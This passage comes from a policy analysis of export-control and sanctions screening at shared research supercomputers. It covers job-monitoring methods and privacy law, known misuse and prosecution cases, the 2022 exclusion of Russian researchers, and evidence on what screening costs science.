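A European centre could hardly copy that clause. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis and a stated purpose for using personal data, including job records with usernames, and limits the data to what is necessary for that purpose. Protecting the machine and obeying sanctions law are strong reasons to keep some of these records for a time, but weaker reasons to read everyone's files or store network traffic indefinitely.

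Users also have commercial and ethical reasons for secrecy. A company that pays for time on Leonardo may have an unpatented design in its input files, and a hospital group may have patient scans. If centres routinely inspected such files, some users would go elsewhere.

Hardware readings and fuzzy hashes avoid part of the conflict, because the readings contain no code, data or model weights and a fuzzy hash does not disclose the contents of a program. However, SIREN also records user numbers and the libraries a program loads, which could reveal what an unpublished project is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical measurements of chips revealed the design and weights of neural networks. One reading a second is probably safe, but ten million a second may not be. Given Rahman and Tajdari's results, a centre does not seem to need the faster readings just to tell whether a job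 is AI training.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a more private method, confidential computing, in which special hardware lets a customer prove certain facts about a job without showing the code or data. This might let a customer prove that a run stayed below a certain number of operations, but not that nobody will use the model for weapons, because future use is not part of the computation.

### What a small centre can do

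Few centres could run all these checks. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports that staff at many of the German centres it surveyed still looked through job data by hand to find faulty jobs, although some had scripts that notified users automatically. *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026) describes programs that search logs and sensor data for anomalies, but they are meant to find failing hardware and software, and an unusual job is far more likely to be faulty than illegal.

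A centre with one part-time export-control officer should start with the checks that other people or software can do. Home institutions can verify users' identities, and requiring a second factor at login would make stolen passwords, like those of 2020, much less useful. Software can screen names, and if it also has users' dates of birth, the reviews in the example above would take about a day. The centre's administrators can put listed programs in restricted groups once and leave them there.

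A weekly script is probably enough to check job records. It could list every project that used more than 64 AI chips for over a day but described no AI work in its application. The list would be short on most machines, and an e-mail to the principal investigator would settle most cases. The officer's remaining time is best spent on projects whose subjects are close to items on a control list. If a centre had 500 projects and 25 of them dealt with engines, re-entry, cryptanalysis or pathogens, spending an hour a year on each with a second scientist would take 25 hours.

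The officer should collect only the warnings that staff have time to read, because unread warnings protect nobody. American and German authorities can also treat someone who ignores warning signs as having known of the problem, so a centre with 200 unopened alerts could be in a worse legal position than one that ran a narrower check and answered all twenty of its alerts.

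## What screening costs research and what it prevents

Screening takes staff time, and some checks turn away people who have done nothing wrong. Whether screening is worthwhile depends on how often people misuse shared supercomputers and how much legitimate research the checks prevent. There is very little public evidence of misuse. There is more evidence of how screening burdens research, but most of it measures the effects of war, sanctions or research-security policy as a whole, and supercomputer access is a small part of these.

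### Known cases

No one appears to have been prosecuted, in any publicly known case, for using a shared academic supercomputer on behalf of a weapons programme or a sanctioned party. The closest known case concerns ACCESS, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that gives researchers free time on supercomputers at American universities. The project leader must normally be based in the United States but can add collaborators abroad. In a letter to NSF in January, the House Select Committee on China (2026) alleged that Chinese institutions on American blacklists, including the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, held approved logins.

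The committee's main evidence was a menu on the login page. Reporters who searched it for "China" also found dozens of Chinese universities, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026). Such menus list institutions whose login systems the service recognises, and a listing does not show that anyone there had an account or ran a job. *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, opened by suggesting that the United States might have paid for Chinese nuclear weapons research, but conceded that the extent of the access "remains unclear".

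NSF then checked its users. By May it had found "a number of ineligible users" and closed their accounts, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026). The committee did not say how many there were or name them, and it did not mention any misuse. Some may have been eligible when they joined, because ACCESS (2025) announced only on 1 October 2025 that users must not be associated with organisations on several American blacklists. A week earlier, it had tightened its rules on affiliations and e-mail addresses without cancelling existing allocations (ACCESS, *Important update*, 2025).

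The cases that prosecutors and regulators have brought against people and institutions in research concern software, equipment and data. The US Department of Justice's *In re Universities Space Research Association* describes how Soong, who handled software sales at a research association under a NASA contract, helped to export flight-control software to a blacklisted Chinese university. He hid the sale behind an intermediary and later fabricated evidence that he had checked the buyer. He pleaded guilty in January 2023. Soong seems to have been responsible for the checking himself, so the case is a good argument for having a second person review sensitive decisions.

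North Dakota State University's list *Historical Export Control cases* includes a 2013 case in which BIS charged the University of Massachusetts at Lowell over an atmospheric testing device. The device needed no licence for most destinations, but its recipient was on the Entity List.

The largest cases are commercial. Cadence, an American company, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling chip-design tools to front companies for the National University of Defense Technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$140 million penalty for illegal exports* (2025) lists as an aggravating factor the university's role in helping to develop supercomputers that can simulate nuclear explosions. In a smuggling case, prosecutors want to confiscate 50 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology*. CRN's *Supermicro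 Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities* cites a Reuters report that four Chinese universities acquired servers containing Nvidia chips within a year.

Remote access has so far been a commercial problem too. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote use of American AI chips. These cases show that barred parties want computing power and will break the law to get it, but not that anyone has sought it through a research allocation. A military university that can buy servers and build supercomputers has less reason to try.

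American politicians also cite joint publications as evidence of a threat. *Containment Breach*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, counted about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that had both Department of Energy support and Chinese partners. About 2,200 of them involved organisations in China's defence research and industry. This is a reason to look more closely at some partnerships, but a joint paper does not show that the Chinese authors used an American supercomputer or that the research contributed to a weapon.

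### What the lack of cases shows

The absence of prosecutions is weak evidence that misuse is rare. BIS has held since 2009 that computing time is not an export, so American prosecutors have often had no export offence to charge. To bring a case, they would have needed a sanctions violation, a controlled transfer or deliberate help with certain weapons. Misuse is also hard to detect, because a calculation run under false pretences looks like any other job and does not leave the invoices and customs forms that smuggled servers do. A centre that becomes suspicious can close the account without telling the public, and intelligence agencies may choose not to disclose what they know.

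The lack of known cases is still some evidence against frequent, blatant misuse, which would probably have become public by now. Universities have run shared supercomputers for four decades, and the House committee had a strong incentive to publicise any real case it found. Rare, careful misuse might have stayed hidden, and one successful missile project could do more harm than hundreds of minor breaches.

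Screening may also work by discouraging people from applying, which would leave no violations to record. That possibility cannot justify any particular check, because a useless check would also produce a record with no violations.

### How Russian users lost access in 2022

The clearest example of mass exclusion from European supercomputers followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. CSC (2022) announced its restrictions a week later. *Measures in response to Russian invasion of Ukraine* (DESY, 2022) set out the rules at DESY, a German physics laboratory, and Andersson (2022) addressed *EU sanctions* to users of Berzelius, a Swedish supercomputer for AI. EUROfusion, the European fusion research consortium, also closed its computing systems to some users. All four avoided excluding people by citizenship but differed in whom they excluded.

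| Organisation | Announcement | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|
| CSC, Finland | 3 March 2022 | Users in Russian organisations and anyone connecting from a Russian network |
| DESY, Germany | 15 March 2022 | Employees and members of Russian and Belarusian institutions |
| Berzelius, Sweden | 18 March 2022 | People living in Russia or Belarus |
| EUROfusion | Soon after the invasion | Scientists based in Russia or Belarus |

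A Russian physicist who lived in Helsinki and worked for a Finnish university could have kept her access under all four rules. A French physicist who worked remotely from Lyon for an institute in Moscow would have lost his access at CSC and DESY. The Swedish rule did not exclude him because of where he lived, but it prohibited any use intended to share results for use in Russia, so he could hardly have done his job on Swedish systems.

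Andersson's explanation helps show why a centre would refuse a plainly civil project. He read the amended EU sanctions as banning technical assistance as well as exports, and as treating access to a dual-use machine as a form of assistance. On this reading, the sanctions go much further than ordinary dual-use law, and a Russian climate scientist's purpose does not matter.

Neither Andersson nor EUROfusion said how many people lost access. CSC later added network monitoring to block connections from sanctioned countries, but the number of blocked connections would not measure how many researchers had given up trying to connect.

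Joint projects stopped as well. On 4 March 2022, the European Commission announced in *Commission suspends cooperation with Russia on research and innovation* that it would sign no new research contracts with Russian organisations and would suspend payments under existing ones. Research Professional News reported that this affected 18 ongoing Horizon 2020 projects. Following their funder's policy, the Jülich centre and the Technical University of Darmstadt also suspended a supercomputing collaboration with Moscow State University's computing centre, according to VI-HPS's *Partners*.

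Some of these decisions also harmed researchers outside Russia. DESY suspended unpublished papers with Russian or Belarusian co-authors, which could have kept a German doctoral student waiting to publish work she had already finished.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, moved more slowly. In December 2023, its council decided to end cooperation with Russia in November 2024. Heise online's *CERN* reports that the decision affected more than 400 people from Russian and Belarusian institutes, down from about 1,000 at the start of the invasion. About 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, but CERN let them use its data for another year to finish their work.

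These figures cover all of CERN's work, not only computing. They suggest that notice matters, because with eleven months' warning a scientist can look for another employer and a student can finish a thesis. CSC's users had at most a week between the invasion and the announcement. CERN also lost the Russian computing centres that had helped to process its data, so both sides lost computing capacity.

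### Joint papers with Russia and China

Studies of joint papers show less change than the announcements of 2022 suggested. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) found that collaboration between nine western EU countries and Russia remained largely stable from 2021 to 2024. The main fall was in physics and astronomy papers that also involved other countries, where the estimated collaboration rate dropped from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent. The rate in medicine rose from 4.2 to 4.7 per cent.

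*Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026) compared the older EU members with those that joined in 2004 or later. In one of its two databases, two-country collaboration with Russia fell among the older members but rose sharply among the newer ones. In both databases, collaboration that also involved third countries became less intense in both groups.

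These results probably understate the effect of the restrictions. Papers can appear years after the research, so a paper from 2023 may use calculations from 2021. The data also end in 2024, too early to show the effects of CERN's break with Russia that November.

Migration data show a larger change. Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, tracked the addresses on researchers' papers and found that more than 5,500 scholars who had left Russia first published from an address abroad in 2023. Ding estimated the long-term trend and looked for breaks in 2014, when the conflict began, and in 2022. Departures jumped by about 3,300 in 2022 and then followed a steeper trend. However, the data end in 2023, so the new trend is based on only two years. The method also cannot separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of the war itself or fear of the Russian government.

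Ding found that scholars who stayed in Russia produced less work in nuclear physics, plasma physics and some areas of materials science, and attributes this partly to lost equipment, software licences and foreign contacts. Orlova (2026), who runs a media project for Russian scientists, also finds that the consequences differ greatly between disciplines. A decline in nuclear or plasma physics is a loss to science, but a government that wants to slow Russian weapons research might count it as a success.

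Restrictions on work with China have not clearly reduced collaboration in the fields they target. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell after 2018. The drop was 3 to 6 percentage points in fields close to military technology, such as computer science and engineering, but 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. If security policy had been the main cause, one would expect larger drops in the fields close to military technology.

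Wagner's totals imply that the number of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025. Their overall share fell partly because the number of purely domestic papers grew faster. Wagner does not claim to measure the effect of any policy. A field that starts with a small share of foreign co-authored papers also has fewer percentage points to lose.

In a preliminary analysis, Wagner found that computer scientists in China used fewer security-related terms in their titles and abstracts after 2018, while such terms became more common worldwide. If researchers are rewording their work to avoid attention, a computing centre that judges projects by their abstracts will do so less accurately as screening spreads.

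### Funding and careers in the United States

The best-designed study of costs concerns American scientists who worked with Chinese colleagues. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 scientists in the United States who had published at least three papers with Chinese partners between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners came from elsewhere. After 2018, those with Chinese partners received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than one would expect from the other group's experience. The two groups had not differed significantly before then. The total funding of those with Chinese partners fell by an estimated 10.8 per cent, although this result could more easily be due to chance.

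By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the scientists with Chinese partners had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the group with Chinese partners but 64 per cent of those in it who stopped. The study used software to infer descent from names, which inevitably produces errors.

Changing topics helped some scientists limit their losses, but it did not protect those of Asian descent, those early in their careers or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. Senior scientists lost more money on average but benefited from changing topics.

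The comparison makes it unlikely that general changes in American science explain the results, but it is less able to rule out events that affected work with China in particular, such as pandemic travel restrictions. It also captures the effects of a whole political climate, including criminal investigations of academics, so the 17.5 per cent does not measure the effect of checking users' names or affiliations. The main lesson for computing centres is that a policy aimed at institutions abroad can harm people at home, and that those with the least secure careers have the most trouble adapting.

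### Who bears the cost

Delay hurts doctoral students more than professors because a student's contract ends on a fixed date. The US Department of Energy recommends allowing 45 days for a background check, which is about an eighth of a one-year allocation but half of a three-month one. This is only a planning figure. Some checks may take a week and others six months, and a student from Iran needs to know the range before she chooses a thesis topic.

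Some rules exclude people regardless of nationality. ACCESS does not admit retired or self-employed researchers without an institution, even as members of someone else's project. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, one of the sites that provide ACCESS with computing time, says it began deactivating accounts with addresses from general e-mail services in January 2026. Such rules make affiliations easier to check, and most users can comply in a few minutes, but a retired climate scientist who still publishes loses access.

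Large universities can handle new rules more easily than small ones. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that NSF's planned ban on working with blacklisted organisations would replace case-by-case approval and cover those organisations' employees. The University of Kentucky expected to receive 37.3 million dollars from NSF in the 2026 fiscal year, according to its *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. The university has a team that screens foreign partners for its researchers. A small college with two NSF grants would have to check the same lists and might have to give the job to someone in its accounts office.

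Unclear rules also hinder research, because a cautious institution may forbid more than the law does. The University of Kentucky warned its staff that the ban might begin on 1 October, although NSF had not yet defined "collaboration". Aalto University's *Restrictive measures on account of the Russian aggression on Ukraine* strongly recommended that its staff in Finland avoid research with anyone affiliated with a Russian or Belarusian institution, even where academic freedom would protect their choice. Aalto had concluded that the extensive sanctions made such work very difficult to do legally. Peck reported that some US universities have cut foreign ties because of the Pentagon's order.

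For small institutions, sharing expertise is cheaper than hiring specialists. CSC has begun to organise a network in which Finnish universities and research organisations develop common practices on export controls and sanctions. Such a network helps with questions such as how to interpret a new regulation, but each university still needs someone who knows its researchers.

Scientists also describe losses that databases do not record. In *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023), Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, argued that scientific sanctions deprived young Russians and Belarusians of international experience and shut Europeans out of future experiments in Russia. He thought the security risk was minimal because Russian military scientists do not publish in open journals. Like the general argument from open publication, his reasoning does not account for what papers leave out.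 He was also making a case against the sanctions and did not measure their effects.

### Whether excluded researchers find other machines

Evidence from Russia only partly supports the common objection that researchers who lose access through screening simply move to a Chinese or domestic supercomputer. Moscow State University built a new machine, MSU-270, from parts it bought through a Chinese company. Academics from elsewhere could apply to use the university's two older supercomputers, but only its employees could use the new one, according to T-invariant's *“Sunny Peak” of Sparrow Hills* (2024). The Insider reported in 2026 that even staff of the university's computing centre could not use it. A biologist in Novosibirsk who lost her account in Finland therefore could not use MSU-270, the most powerful new machine in Moscow, though she could still apply for time on the older Lomonosov-2.

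Tom's Hardware's *Six Russian supercomputer centers pool resources to tackle modern scientific workloads* describes a consortium of other Russian centres that have trouble buying modern processors because of sanctions. Pooling lets a single project use more computing at a time, but it does not add any processors.

Some researchers may be able to use Chinese machines. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, found that American government departments had funded more than 100 research projects that used Chinese supercomputers under US sanctions. Scientists with the right partners can evidently run calculations on them. That does not show that an Iranian student without a Chinese supervisor could do so, or that she could move her software and data without losing months.

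Many researchers relocate instead. Ding lists China among the main destinations for scholars leaving Russia, along with the United States, Germany and Britain. The scientists who stayed at CERN did so by joining institutes in Europe or the United States. Moving is much more feasible for an established physicist whom other laboratories want than for someone with sick parents, no savings or a passport that makes visas hard to get.

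The objection also weakens the case against screening, because excluding researchers who can easily move to another machine does them little harm, even if it also protects little. When moving is hard, screening hinders weapons designers more, but it also does more harm to innocent researchers. The worst result would be a system in which governments find other machines for their weapons designers but students are left without one. Russia's new closed supercomputer suggests that this could happen.

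### What operators would have to publish

Operators already publish usage figures. ACCESS counted 58,952 people with an allocation between September 2022 and June 2026, and more than 4,000 researchers run jobs in a typical month. These totals do not separate users abroad from those in the United States. The count of Chinese and Russian citizens in the 2024 Senate proposal covers nationality but does not single out supercomputers.

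To compare costs with benefits, each operator would have to publish at least four things every year:

- **Refusals:** how many people and projects it turned away or restricted, out of how many applicants, and whether the reason was a sanctions list, an affiliation, a location, a nationality or the subject of the work.
- **Appeals:** how many people challenged a decision, how many succeeded and how long they waited.
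- **Waiting times:** the median delay that screening added, and the delay for the slowest tenth of applicants, because an average can hide a few students who waited half a year.
- **Confirmed violations:** how many it found, what kind they were and which check revealed them.

The last figure needs careful definitions, because NSF's "ineligible users" could include cases as different as an out-of-date affiliation, a false declaration and an unlicensed transfer of missile software. NSF now reviews international users every six months, so it could publish a breakdown by type of case twice a year with little extra work. Centres with few users from a country would have to combine figures across several countries or years, because a report of one refused Syrian could identify her to everyone in her department.

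Violations that a centre happens to notice would still say little about those it misses. A random audit would help. Suppose a centre examines *n* randomly chosen projects and finds no violation. If the true share of projects with violations is *p*, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 per cent gives an upper limit of roughly

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an audit of 300 projects found no violations, the centre could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all projects had any. On a system with 2,000 projects, about 20 could still have violations. If the auditors would recognise only half of all violations, the limit doubles to 2 per cent. An audit of this size could therefore rule out widespread misuse, but it could miss an individual dangerous project.

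Refusal counts also exclude people who never apply because they expect to be refused. A centre could estimate this loss by introducing a new check in some departments before others and comparing how applications change, much as Li and colleagues compared two groups of scientists. GWDG's plan to introduce its rules in stages suited such a comparison, but the centre would need application figures from before each stage.
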